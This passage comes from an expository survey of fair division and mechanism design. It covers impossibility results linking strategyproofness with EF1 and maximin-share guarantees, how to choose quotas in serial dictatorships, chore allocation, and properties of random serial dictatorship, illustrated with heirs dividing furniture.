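The quotas therefore add up to at most (n − 1) + 2 = n + 1. Quotas of 1, 1, …, 1, 2 reach this bound and satisfy EF1. Each earlier agent could have taken either of the last agent's two items but preferred her own, so she does not envy the last agent once one of those items is removed. The last agent does not envy any other agent once that agent's only item is removed.

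With three heirs and six items, two must go to the charity shop, and with five agents and twenty items, the organiser must discard fourteen.

### Two agents, without neutrality

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* shows that, with two agents, giving up neutrality allows almost no gain in fairness if the mechanism must be strategyproof and hand out every item.

The proof relies on the concept of control. An agent *strongly desires* a set of items if she values each item in it more than everything outside it put together. She *controls* the set if she gets all of it whenever she strongly desires it. Suppose both agents strongly desire the set S, and the mechanism gives all of it to Ada. If Ben could get any item in S by changing his report, he would gain by lying, because he values that item more than everything outside S. Strategyproofness rules this out, so Ada gets S whatever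 Ben reports. If her values change but she still strongly desires S, she must still get it, since she could submit her old report. Ada therefore controls S.

When S is a single item, one of the agents must get it, so each item is controlled by some agent. Control of single items doesn't harm EF1 or the maximin share, but control of a pair does. If Ada controls the armchair and the bookcase as a pair and strongly desires both, she gets both. If Ben cares about almost nothing else, he gets almost none of his maximin share and still envies Ada after one item is removed from her bundle.

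A fair mechanism must therefore avoid giving any agent control of a pair. With three or more items, every mechanism that avoids this works the same way. The organiser sorts the items into two groups in advance, each agent picks one item from her own group, and the other agent gets the rest of that group.

With five or more items, one group contains at least three, and EF1 can fail. Suppose that group is Ben's, and he values three of its items and Ada's pick from her own group about equally, and the other items very little. He gets one of these four items and Ada gets three, so he prefers her bundle even after one item is removed from it. If Ada has no group of her own, she gets everything except Ben's pick, and if he values all the items equally, he envies her by more. With four items in two groups of two, EF1 always holds.

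The best possible guarantee on the maximin share is 1/⌊m/2⌋, the same as the formula for neutral mechanisms gives for two agents.

### Counting only clear gains

The impossibility also holds under a weaker form of strategyproofness. Chernulich and Yenmez call a mechanism **weakly strategyproof** if no misreport gets an agent a bundle that pairwise dominates the one she would get by reporting honestly. This condition allows a lie that replaces {b, c} with {a, d}, since neither bundle pairwise dominates the other.

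A stricter version of EF1 compares bundles by pairwise dominance. An agent's own bundle must dominate any other agent's bundle once some item is removed from that bundle, so the guarantee holds whatever her values are. The sizes of any two bundles can then differ by at most one, because a bundle can't dominate a larger one.

Every picking sequence that satisfies this version proceeds in rounds. Suppose all agents rank the items identically and Ada makes her third pick before Ben makes his second. Even without one of her first three items, she has two that Ben prefers to his second item, so his bundle can't dominate what remains of hers. The same reasoning applies to later picks. If at least two agents receive more than one item, picking in rounds means that somebody else picks between one agent's turns. By the earlier lemma about interleaved sequences, some agent can then gain by lying, so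 the sequence isn't even weakly strategyproof.

For two agents with at least two items each, Chernulich and Yenmez extend this result from picking sequences to all non-wasteful and neutral mechanisms. The proof is short with four items. Each agent gets two items, and when both report the ranking a, b, c, d, EF1 gives each of them one of the best two. Let Ada be the agent who gets a, and suppose she gets {a, c} while Ben gets {b, d}. By neutrality, she gets her first and third choices whenever their rankings agree. Now suppose Ben's true ranking is b, d, a, c, while Ada's is still a, b, c, d.

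- If Ada copied Ben's report, she would get the first and third items on his list, b and a. These are her two favourites, so weak strategyproofness requires that she get them by reporting honestly.
- Ben is then left with {c, d}. If he copied Ada's report, he would get {b, d}, which he prefers.

So one of them must gain by lying. If Ada gets {a, d} when the two agree, the same argument works with Ben ranking the items b, c, d, a.

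Neutrality is essential with four items, because the mechanism with two groups of two is strategyproof and satisfies EF1 without it.

### Three or more agents

The proof for two agents works because Ben must get whatever Ada doesn't. With a third agent, Ada's report can change how the other two divide their items, so theorists have needed an extra condition for larger groups.

*Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (Coreno and Balbuzanov, 2022) approaches the problem through professional sports drafts, in which teams take turns picking new players and the weakest team picks first. Leagues want the draft to help weak teams without making them dominant. LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and Chris Bosh were all available in the 2003 draft of the National Basketball Association. In a serial dictatorship, the Cleveland Cavaliers, who had the worst record the season before, could have taken more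 than one of them in a single turn, an advantage that EF1 limits.

Their first impossibility theorem shows that no non-wasteful and weakly strategyproof mechanism can both satisfy EF1 and *respect a priority*, meaning that there is a fixed order in which nobody envies anyone behind her. Their second theorem drops priority and non-wastefulness but requires efficiency under pairwise dominance. Both theorems are about mechanisms that must be able to divide any set of items, so they don't imply that EF1 fails for every number of items.

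*Booster draft mechanisms for multi-object assignment* (Caspari, 2026) studies agents who all receive the same number of items. As Chernulich and Yenmez report its theorem, efficiency under pairwise dominance and weak strategyproofness are together incompatible with even a much milder limit on envy in this setting. If each agent receives ten items, for example, no mechanism with both properties can guarantee that envy disappears once the best five items are removed from the envied bundle and the worst five from the envious agent's own.

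The following results all rule out EF1, and all but the last two assume that the mechanism is non-wasteful:

| Result | Agents | Standard of honesty | Other conditions | Where EF1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* | 2 | strategyproof | none | five or more items |
| Chernulich and Yenmez | 2 | weakly strategyproof | neutral | four or more items |
| Chernulich and Yenmez | any number | strategyproof | neutral, nonbossy | n + 2 or more items |
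| Coreno and Balbuzanov | any number | weakly strategyproof | respects a priority | some set of items |
| Coreno and Balbuzanov | any number | weakly strategyproof | efficient under pairwise dominance | some set of items |
| Caspari | any number | weakly strategyproof | efficient under pairwise dominance | equal bundles of two or more items |

Nobody knows whether a strategyproof mechanism can be non-wasteful and EF1 when three or more agents each receive at least two items, if the mechanism may be bossy and inefficient. Coreno and Balbuzanov conjecture that non-wastefulness, EF1 and weak strategyproofness are incompatible. Chernulich and Yenmez confirmed this for neutral mechanisms with two agents, but they also found a non-wasteful, neutral, strategyproof and EF1 mechanism that divides five items among three agents. That mechanism is bossy and gives one agent only one item, so it doesn't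 settle the case where everyone gets at least two.

The maximin bound has a similar gap, since Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open how well a bossy or non-neutral mechanism could do for three or more agents.

### What honest reports would make possible

If strategyproofness isn't required, an organiser can hand out every item and still satisfy EF1 by using a round robin. Suppose Ben picks after Ada in every round, and we remove Ada's first pick from her bundle. Ben made his first pick while Ada's second was still available, so he likes his own at least as much. The same is true of his second pick and her third, and so on, so his bundle is at least as good, item by item, as what remains of hers. Ada doesn't envy Ben, because she picked before him in every round.

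Methods that need not be strategyproof can also come much closer to giving every agent the maximin share. With two agents, some division always gives both their full shares. With more agents this is sometimes impossible, but Babaioff and Manaker Morag reported in November 2024 that the best known method guarantees slightly more than three quarters of the share, however many agents and items there are. With five agents and twenty items, the best strategyproof, nonbossy and neutral mechanism guarantees an eighth of the share.

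A procedure called bag-filling guarantees each agent at least half of her maximin share. Each agent's values are first scaled so that this share is 1. As long as some item is worth at least a half to someone, she takes it and leaves. The organiser then puts the remaining items into a bag one at a time until somebody values the bag at a half or more. That person takes the bag and leaves, and the organiser starts another. Everyone still waiting valued the bag at less than a half before its last item went in, and valued that item at less than a half too. They therefore value each bag that leaves at less than 1, and enough remains for the last person. The procedure isn't strategyproof, because an agent who expects no competition can understate her values and wait for a fuller bag.

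The honest outcome of a round robin might survive some strategic behaviour. Coreno and Balbuzanov prove that honest reporting gives an agent with additive values the best possible worst case. In the earlier example, where Ada and Ben alternated over four items, Ada gained by picking b before a because Ben ranked a last. If Ben had ranked a first, her lie would have got her {b, c} instead of the {a, c} that honesty guarantees. A cautious agent who knows nothing about the others should therefore be honest. Coreno and Balbuzanov also cite a proof by Amanatidis and others that the allocation is EF1 by the agents' true values at every pure Nash equilibrium of round robin, where no agent can gain by changing only her own report. But not all agents are cautious, and the students at Harvard Business School did manipulate their course draft.

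### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The bounds for strategyproof mechanisms describe the worst possible profile, but some bad cases can arise without an unlikely coincidence of tastes. Suppose five agents share 1,000 items with quotas of 200 each, and the last agent to choose cares about only five items. If the others' tastes are unrelated to hers, each of the five items is still available at her turn with probability 1/5. The chance that she gets none of them is about (4/5)⁵, or one in three, and it is higher if the others like the same items.

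Agents with broader tastes do much better. When all three heirs value the six items at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each has a maximin share of 7:

| Quotas of Ada, Ben and Cleo | Ada gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | EF1 here | Guaranteed fraction of the maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 11 | 7 | 3 | no | 0 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 | no | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | yes | 0 |

In this example, quotas of 1, 2 and 3 give everyone at least 6 and satisfy EF1, but they guarantee nothing in general, because Ada and Ben might take the only three items Cleo wants. Quotas of 1, 1 and 4 have the best guarantee, but here they leave Ben with 5 and Cleo with 10.

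## Choosing quotas to compensate those who pick late

The organiser of a constrained serial dictatorship has to choose the quotas, and a larger quota can make up for a late turn. If Ada picks before Ben and they share three items, giving Ada one and Ben two (ABB) looks fairer than giving Ada two and Ben one (AAB). With four items, the choice between AABB and ABBB is harder because it depends on how much the items differ in value and how often Ada takes something Ben wanted.

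Bouveret and colleagues make the comparison precise with a model that has three ingredients:

- **Scores.** Every agent values her favourite item at s₁, her second favourite at s₂ and so on, with the same list of scores for everyone. A bundle is worth the sum of its scores.
- **A distribution over rankings.** In the two simplest cases, either all agents have the same ranking, or each agent's ranking is independent of the others' and every ranking is equally likely.
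- **An objective.** Each list of quotas gives each agent an expected utility. The organiser picks the list with the highest total, the highest minimum or the highest product of these expected utilities.

None of this uses the agents' own reports, so the quotas are fixed in advance and the mechanism remains strategyproof.

Suppose Ada and Ben each score four items 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. If their rankings are identical, AABB gives Ada the two best items and Ben the two worst. If their rankings are independent, Ada leaves Ben a random pair of items, worth 2.5 each to him on average.

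| Rankings | AABB: Ada | AABB: Ben | ABBB: Ada | ABBB: Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Independent | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7.5 |

ABBB has the higher minimum when the rankings are identical (4 against 3), and AABB does when they are independent (5 against 4). In both cases, the sequence with the higher minimum also has the higher product. If the rankings are identical with probability p and independent otherwise, Ben expects 5 − 2p under AABB, so AABB has the higher minimum whenever p is below a half.

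The scores matter as much as the rankings. If the scores are 8, 4, 2 and 1, Ada's first pick is worth more than the other three items together, and ABBB gives the higher minimum in both cases (7 against 3, and 8 against 7.5).

### Finding the best quotas

An organiser can maximise the lowest expected utility among the agents without checking every list of quotas. Bouveret and colleagues start with every quota at zero, repeatedly add one to the quota of whichever agent currently has the lowest expected utility, and record the highest minimum found so far.

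In their example, Ada and Ben share five items with scores 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, and their rankings are independent:

| Quotas of Ada and Ben | Ada expects | Ben expects | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| 1, 2 | 50 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 1, 3 | 50 | 52.4 | 50 |
| 2, 3 | 60 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

Ben's 42 in the second row is an average. He gets 50 with probability 4/5, when his favourite is still there, and 10 otherwise. In the last step Ada's expected utility is lower than Ben's, so the organiser gives her a second item. This reduces Ben's expected utility so much that the minimum of the two falls, so the organiser returns to quotas of 1 and 3 and gives the leftover item to Ben, who picks last. The final quotas are 1 and 4, with expected utilities of 50 and 53.6.

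The procedure can't miss a better list. Suppose some list has a higher minimum than any found so far and gives each agent at least as many items as she has now. The agent who currently expects least must have a larger quota in that list, because with the same quota and at least as many items taken before her turn, she would do no better than she does now. Giving her one more item therefore never takes her past her quota in the better list. When all the items have been handed out, the two lists must be the same, so the procedure has recorded the better list's minimum.

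This works for any distribution, provided the organiser can calculate or estimate the expected utilities. The total and the product are harder to maximise. One could sample profiles and look for the quotas with the highest average total, but Bouveret and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard.

They do have a fast method for distributions that satisfy *prefix independence*. Under this condition, an agent's expected utility depends only on how many items she takes and how many are already gone, and not on how many agents took them or how they split them. Write u(k, t) for the expected utility of taking k items after t have gone. The organiser works backwards from the last agent, who takes everything that remains. For each earlier agent i and each possible t, the best total that she and the later agents can reach is

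F(i, t) = the largest value, over all k, of u(k, t) + F(i + 1, t + k).

For the minimum or the product, the organiser replaces the plus sign by a minimum or a multiplication.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo pick in that order from seven items, which each of them scores from 7 down to 1. Their rankings are independent, and the organiser wants the lowest expected score to be as high as possible. If Ada takes one item, she gets 7, so the minimum is at most 7. If she takes two, she gets 13, and the best split for the others is two items for Ben and three for Cleo, which gives each an expected score of 12. If she takes three, she gets 18, but the best minimum for Ben and Cleo is 8. The best quotas are therefore 2, 2 and 3.

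With five agents and 300 items, there are about 349 million lists of quotas, but once the organiser has a table of u, this method evaluates only about 137,000 options.

Prefix independence holds when rankings are identical, when they are drawn independently with every ranking equally likely, and for any mixture of the two. Bouveret and colleagues prove that it also holds for the Plackett–Luce model, in which each item has a weight and an agent's ranking comes from drawing items one at a time, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those not yet drawn. Whoever picks next, her favourite remaining item is a draw from the remaining items with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the way earlier picks were divided among agents doesn't matter.

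The condition fails for the Mallows model, another standard choice, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of items it orders differently from a central ranking. There is a counterexample with three agents and three items. An organiser who believes in that model can still use the step-by-step procedure for the minimum, estimating the expected utilities from samples.

Under prefix independence, some list of quotas with the highest minimum expected utility never gives an earlier agent more items than a later one. Suppose Ben has a quota of 3 and Cleo, who picks next, has 2. If they exchange quotas, Ben picks two items from a larger pool than Cleo had, and Cleo picks three. Both now expect at least what Cleo expected before, and nobody else is affected, so the minimum does not fall.

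### What the best quotas look like

If the objective is the total, the first agent can receive more items than anyone else. For the seven items above, the two objectives lead to different quotas:

| Quotas | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 18 | 11.2 | 8 | 37.2 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 3 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 37 | 12 |

Moving an item from Cleo's quota to Ada's adds 0.2 to the total and reduces Cleo's expected utility by a third. If everyone has the same ranking, the total is 28 whatever the quotas are, so the organiser cannot use it to choose between lists of quotas.

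Maximizing the minimum and maximizing the product usually lead to similar but not always identical quotas. With four agents, ten items and scores from 10 down to 1, Bouveret and colleagues find that quotas of 2, 2, 2 and 4 maximize the minimum, while quotas of 2, 2, 3 and 3 maximize the product.

For five agents and seventeen items, scored from 17 down to 1, the quotas that maximize the lowest score any agent gets are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5 if rankings are independent and 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7 if they are identical. In the independent case, only the last agent gets extra items, because each of the others picks from a pool that still contains many items she likes, while the last agent must take whatever is left.

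The pattern persists with more items. Bouveret and colleagues ran their method for five agents with up to 300 items, equally spaced scores and independent rankings. They prove that, under the minimum objective, the gap between the highest and lowest shares of total utility shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. With 300 items, the best quotas are 50, 51, 52, 56 and 91. Each agent then expects slightly over 30 percent of the value she places on all the items, well above an equal share of 20 percent, because agents with different tastes compete less.

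If each score is instead double the next, the last agent receives almost all the items. A few favourites make up nearly all of an agent's value, so the early agents need only a few items each. The last agent has to be nearly certain that her favourites are still available, so the others must take very few.

Bouveret and colleagues fixed five agents and 70 items and varied the rankings from nearly identical to independent, estimating expected utilities from 10,000 sampled profiles. As the rankings became less alike, every agent's expected utility rose, early agents' quotas grew and late agents' quotas shrank. The Mallows and Plackett–Luce models produced very similar curves. With independent rankings, the best quotas were 12, 12, 12, 13 and 21. With identical rankings, several lists of quotas tied for best, including 7, 9, 10, 13 and 31.

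An organiser therefore needs realistic scores and a realistic degree of agreement. Bouveret and colleagues suggest asking a sample of similar people, and tried this with ice cream. Each of 54 participants rated 12 flavours, drawn at random from 62, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating fell almost in a straight line, from 91.4 for a participant's favourite to 5.3 for the twelfth, which supports equally spaced scores. But some participants' ratings dropped quickly and others' slowly.

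Their estimate of agreement is less convincing. For each pair of flavours they measured how lopsided the participants' preferences were, and the average was 0.74 on a scale where 0 means independent tastes and 1 means identical ones. But on average fewer than two participants rated each pair, and a pair that only one person rated counts as complete agreement. Even independent tastes would have produced an average of about 0.65, so the experiment is weak evidence of how similar the participants' tastes were.

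### When the average is not enough

The model is based on expected utilities, and the outcome of a single division can be very different. In the example with quotas of 1 and 4, Ben's expected utility is 53.6, but he gets 17 if Ada takes his favourite item, which happens one time in five, and at least 57 otherwise. The result for any actual profile also depends on the order in which the heirs pick, which the model doesn't specify.

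A cautious organiser could choose the quotas that are best when all agents rank the items identically. The worst that can happen to an agent is that earlier agents have taken the items she likes best, and identical rankings do this to every agent at once. These quotas therefore maximise the lowest utility that can occur at any profile, as long as the agents' values match the scores. If they don't, this guarantee fails. For example, quotas of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5 do not guarantee the last agent any fraction of her maximin share.

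Chernulich and Yenmez use no scores or averages. Because items often don't divide evenly, they ask what an agent who ends up with fewer is owed. Their condition, **no envy toward larger bundles**, requires that an agent with fewer items never envy a larger bundle once one item is removed from it, no matter which. They compare bundles by pairwise dominance, so the condition must hold at every profile and for all additive values that fit the rankings.

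Chernulich and Yenmez prove that a picking sequence meets this condition and is weakly strategyproof if and only if it is a constrained serial dictatorship whose quotas differ by at most one, with the smaller quotas first. Seven items among three heirs, for example, require quotas of 2, 2 and 3. The proof has three steps:

1. A bundle can't dominate a larger one, so after the removal of one item the larger bundle must be no bigger than the smaller one. Quotas therefore differ by at most one.
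2. If an agent with the larger quota picked first and everyone had the same ranking, each of her items would beat all of the other agent's. The smaller quotas must come first.
3. Conversely, an agent who takes k items before someone else takes k + 1 could have had any of the items that the other agent ends up with. Her k items therefore dominate any k of them.

The earlier lemma about interleaved sequences supplies the rest, since it shows that each agent must take all her turns consecutively.

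This is a guarantee for agents with small quotas, who already have the advantage of choosing early. It promises nothing to the last agent beyond one extra item, and if the items divide evenly she doesn't get even that. Chernulich and Yenmez give the example of two fans who share nineteen football tickets. Their condition requires quotas of 9 and 10. With scores 19 down to 1, the quotas with the highest minimum are quite different:

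| Quotas | First fan | Second fan, identical rankings | Second fan, independent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 135 | 55 | 100 |
| 7, 12 | 112 | 78 | 120 |
| 6, 13 | 99 | 91 | 130 |

Chernulich and Yenmez accept that their condition can leave the agent who gets the extra item worse off than the other, reasoning that nobody was entitled to that item. If the fans agree about the games, the second fan gets one more ticket but well under half the value. The condition is too weak for an organiser worried about late turns, and justifying larger differences in quotas requires some assumption about how much the items are worth.

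### When nobody wants the items

When the items are chores, such as shifts or household tasks, the first agent should take more of them because she can choose the least unpleasant, and the last agent should take few because she is left with the worst. Bouveret and colleagues note that their backward method still works if the scores measure how unpleasant the chores are and the organiser swaps maximising and minimising.

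With two agents, swapping their bundles shows why the quotas reverse. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?*, treat each agent's costs as values, run a strategyproof mechanism for desirable items, and then swap the two bundles. Each agent ends up with the chores she did not "win", so her cost is lowest when she wins the most costly bundle she can, which she does by reporting her costs honestly. Suppose the original quotas are 1 for Ada and 9 for Ben. Ada "wins" the chore she dislikes most, and after the swap Ben does that chore while she does the other nine. In effect, Ada picks nine chores first and Ben gets the last one.

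The swap also converts the fairness bounds. For chores, an agent's maximin share is the cost of the worst bundle when she divides the chores into n bundles as evenly as she can. A mechanism is fairer the less an agent's cost can exceed this share. Li and colleagues prove that under the best strategyproof mechanism for two agents and m chores, an agent's cost can reach 2 − 1/⌊m/2⌋ times her maximin share, which is 1.8 times for ten chores.

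With more agents, the contrast with desirable items is sharper. Aziz, Li and Wu (2020), in *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences*, look for the constrained serial dictatorship with the best guarantee. Suppose R chores remain and an agent takes the k she minds least. These cost her at most k/R of what all R would, and the cost of all the chores is at most n times her maximin share. She therefore bears at most kn/R times her share. She also never bears more than k times her share, because no single chore costs more than the share itself. With five agents and twenty chores, the quotas 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 work well:

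| Agent | Chores left | Quota | Most she can bear, in maximin shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When every agent had a quota of four chores, the last agent could bear a burden four times her share, since the four chores left to her might be the only ones she minded. With the same number of desirable items instead of chores, the best guarantee was only an eighth of the share.

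If no agent is to bear more than K times her share, each can take about K/n of the remaining chores on her turn. The pool then shrinks by that fraction at every turn and has to fall to about n chores by the end, so K must grow roughly like the logarithm of m/n. Aziz and colleagues prove that suitable quotas achieve a bound of this order and that no quotas achieve a smaller order. For desirable items, the corresponding loss grows in proportion to m.

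This slow growth comes from making each agent's turns consecutive. *On picking sequences for chores* (Feige and Huang, 2022) constructs interleaved sequences that keep every agent within 1.6 times her maximin share, whatever the number of agents and chores. This guarantee assumes that each agent always takes the chore she minds least, which agents who plan ahead might not do. Randomisation can also avoid the growth. *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a randomised mechanism in which honesty minimises an agent's expected disutility and no outcome gives anyone more than 1.97 times her share.

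Chernulich and Yenmez leave open how their condition should apply to duties. Having fewer duties is better, so an agent who does an extra shift would deserve an earlier pick. But the shifts left at the end are the worst, and it isn't clear when in the sequence she should choose the extra one.

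## Drawing the picking order by lot

Even with well-chosen quotas, someone has to pick last, so an organiser with no good reason to put Ada ahead of Ben can draw the order at random. In a *random serial dictatorship* (RSD), also known as random priority, the agents pick in a random order, with every order equally likely. If agents may take several items, each quota is attached to a place in the order. For example, the first agent to pick might take one item, the second two and the third three.

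Honest reporting remains best, because it is best under every order the organiser might draw. The draw also adds a kind of fairness that no fixed order has, called *equal treatment of equals*. Agents who report the same preferences face the same chances.

However, the final allocation is as unequal as it would be under a fixed order. Suppose three heirs all value six items at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and take two each. Before the draw, each expects a bundle worth 7, a third of the estate. After it, their bundles are worth 11, 7 and 3. Economists say that a property holds *ex ante* if it holds before the draw, and *ex post* if it holds for every allocation the draw can produce. RSD treats equals equally only ex ante.

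### When every heir prefers another lottery

If each agent receives one item, RSD is ex post efficient, meaning that every allocation it can produce is Pareto efficient. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) proposed a stricter test for lotteries, which RSD can fail. *Asymptotic ordinal inefficiency of random serial dictatorship* (Manea, 2009) gives a simplified version of their example, with four agents and four items. Ada and Ben rank the items in the order armchair, bookcase, clock, desk. Cleo and Dora rank them in the order bookcase, armchair, clock, desk.

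The first two heirs in the order always take the armchair and the bookcase between them. Ada gets the armchair if she is first (probability 1/4) or if she is second behind Cleo or Dora (1/6). She gets the bookcase if she is second behind Ben (1/12). The organiser could instead draw the armchair between Ada and Ben, draw the bookcase between Cleo and Dora, and toss a coin to decide which loser gets the clock.

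| Heirs and lottery | Armchair | Bookcase | Clock | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben, RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ada and Ben, separate draws | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cleo and Dora, RSD | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Cleo and Dora, separate draws | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With separate draws, every heir swaps a 1/12 chance of a second choice for a 1/12 chance of a first choice, so all four are better off whatever numerical values they attach to the items. RSD does worse when, for example, Ada and Ben come first and second, and Ben takes the bookcase, which is his second choice but Cleo and Dora's first. The heirs can't fix this by trading afterwards, because Ben won't give up the bookcase for the clock or the desk.

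A random allocation is *ordinally efficient* if no other gives every agent at least as high a chance of her favourite item, at least as high a chance of one of her top two, and so on down her list, with a higher chance somewhere for at least one agent. One item beats another if somebody who might receive the second prefers the first. Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that a random allocation is ordinally efficient exactly when this relation has no cycles. In the example, Ada might get the bookcase but prefers the armchair, and Cleo might get the armchair but prefers the bookcase, so each item beats the other and the allocation is not ordinally efficient.

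Such cycles are common. Manea proves that the share of profiles at which RSD is ordinally efficient falls to zero as the numbers of agents and items grow together. This holds even if some items are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within a fixed limit. The result can fail when there are many copies of each item, such as places at a school. Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima show that the inefficiency becomes small if the copies of each item greatly outnumber the kinds of item.

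Bogomolnaia and Moulin's alternative, the *probabilistic serial* rule, is always ordinally efficient. The organiser treats each item as a cake. All the agents eat at the same speed, each from her favourite cake that still has some left, and the share of a cake an agent eats becomes her probability of getting the item. In the example, this produces the same chances as the separate draws. Parag Pathak compared the two rules on data from New York City's school admissions. According to Manea, about 50 percent of students had a clearly better lottery under the probabilistic serial rule and about 6 percent under RSD. For the rest, the rankings did not determine which lottery was better.

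But the probabilistic serial rule isn't strategyproof. Suppose Ada ranks three items a, b, c, Ben ranks them b, a, c, and Cleo ranks them b, c, a. If Ada is honest, she gets a with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4. If she moves b to the top of her list, she gets a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 1/6. She gains from the lie if she likes a and b almost equally and has no use for c.

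*Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) proposes mixing the two rules. The agents report once, and the organiser uses the probabilistic serial rule with some fixed probability and RSD otherwise. If Ada values c at zero, her lie helps her under the pure probabilistic serial rule when b is worth more than 3/4 as much to her as a. With an equal mixture, it helps her only when b is worth more than 7/8 as much. Mennle and Seuken call such mixtures partially strategyproof, because honesty is best for agents whose values for different items are far enough apart.

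### What singles out the random serial dictatorship

RSD is strategyproof and ex post efficient, and it treats equals equally. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with three agents and three items, no other mechanism has all three properties. Economists tried for two decades to extend this result to larger problems. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) proved that RSD is the only such mechanism in exactly two cases, when there are at most three agents and any number of items, and when there are four agents and four items. Their result assumes that there are at least two agents and two items and that everyone prefers any item to nothing. Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers had already constructed other mechanisms with the three properties for five or more agents and five or more items.

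With four agents and four items, no mechanism can be strategyproof and ordinally efficient and treat equals equally. Ordinal efficiency implies ex post efficiency, so by the uniqueness result RSD is the only candidate, and it fails ordinal efficiency in the example above. Bogomolnaia and Moulin had proved this incompatibility in 2001 without the uniqueness result. Strengthening either of the other two properties also leads to an impossibility. Ben Zaquen and Holzman report that Sophie Bade showed that no mechanism can be ex post efficient and treat equals equally if strategyproofness must extend to coalitions, and that Alexander Nesterov showed that no mechanism can be strategyproof, ex post efficient and envy-free.

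With four heirs and only two items, an armchair and a bookcase, it is easy to build a mechanism that improves on RSD. If two heirs rank the armchair first and the other two rank the bookcase first, the organiser holds a separate draw for each item between the two heirs who rank it first. At all other profiles the organiser uses RSD. Ada's chances depend on how many heirs, including her, share her favourite:

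| Heirs with Ada's favourite | Chance of her favourite | Chance of the other item |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/2 (RSD: 5/12) | 0 (RSD: 1/12) |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Ada always has a one-half chance of getting something, so a lie can only change which item she gets. Suppose one other heir shares Ada's favourite, the armchair, and Ada claims to prefer the bookcase. Three heirs then rank the bookcase first, and her chance of the armchair falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Lying also reduces her chance of getting her favourite in the other three rows. The mechanism is therefore strategyproof. It also treats equals equally and is ex post efficient, and no heir does worse under it than under RSD.

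In large problems, Ben Zaquen and Holzman find mechanisms other than RSD even after adding nonbossiness and several further conditions. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, restores uniqueness with a version of monotonicity for lotteries. If every agent's item in some allocation only rises in her ranking, the probability of that allocation must not fall. Basteck proves that RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition, is ex post efficient and treats equals equally. Equal treatment here means that two allocations are equally likely if they differ only by an exchange between two agents with identical reports. The theorem allows any numbers of agents and items, several copies of an item, and agents who may prefer to take nothing.

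The two-item mechanism fails Basteck's condition. If all four heirs rank the armchair first, Ada gets the armchair and Ben the bookcase with probability 1/12. Suppose Cleo and Dora then move the bookcase to the top of their lists. They get no item in this allocation and already ranked that outcome last, so the condition requires that the probability not fall. But the organiser now holds separate draws, so Ben can't get the bookcase and the probability falls to zero. Under RSD it stays at 1/12, the chance that Ada comes first and Ben second.

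The proof assumes that some other mechanism meets the conditions and derives a contradiction. The following sketch covers the case with as many items as agents.

1. Suppose the other mechanism and RSD give some allocation different probabilities. The allocation must be Pareto efficient, so it is the outcome of some serial dictatorship. Let z be the item that the last agent in that order takes.
2. Everyone else prefers her own item to z, so she can move z to the bottom of her ranking without moving anything past her own item. By monotonicity, the probability of the allocation stays the same under both mechanisms, so they still disagree.
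3. Either the last agent can move z to the bottom of her ranking too while some disagreement remains, or she gets z in every allocation on which the mechanisms disagree. In the latter case, the proof fixes her report and sets her aside.
4. Repeating these steps for further items leads to a profile at which all the agents who haven't been set aside report the same ranking. The disputed allocations now differ only in how these agents share the same items, so equal treatment makes them equally likely under each mechanism. The other mechanism can't make one of them likelier than RSD does and another less likely, as it would have to if its probabilities are to add up to one.

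Basteck's theorem also shows that randomising over a more elaborate mechanism brings no gain. An organiser might take one of Pycia and Ünver's trading mechanisms, in which agents own items and exchange them, and draw the agents' roles by lot. If the original mechanism is strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient, the randomised version is ex post efficient and satisfies monotonicity for lotteries. It also treats equals equally because the roles are random, so by the theorem it is RSD. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez had proved this in 1998 for agents who start with random items and trade, and Bade later proved it for all strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient mechanisms with one copy of each item.

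### How much envy the draw leaves

One person can envy another before the draw, even though the draw treats everyone alike and nobody can gain by copying someone else's report. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to the heirs. Ada ranks the armchair just above the bookcase, Ben ranks the bookcase just above the armchair, and neither has any use for the clock. Cleo ranks the armchair just above the clock and has no use for the bookcase.

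| Orders that lead to this outcome | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | armchair | bookcase | clock |
| 2 of 6 | clock | bookcase | armchair |
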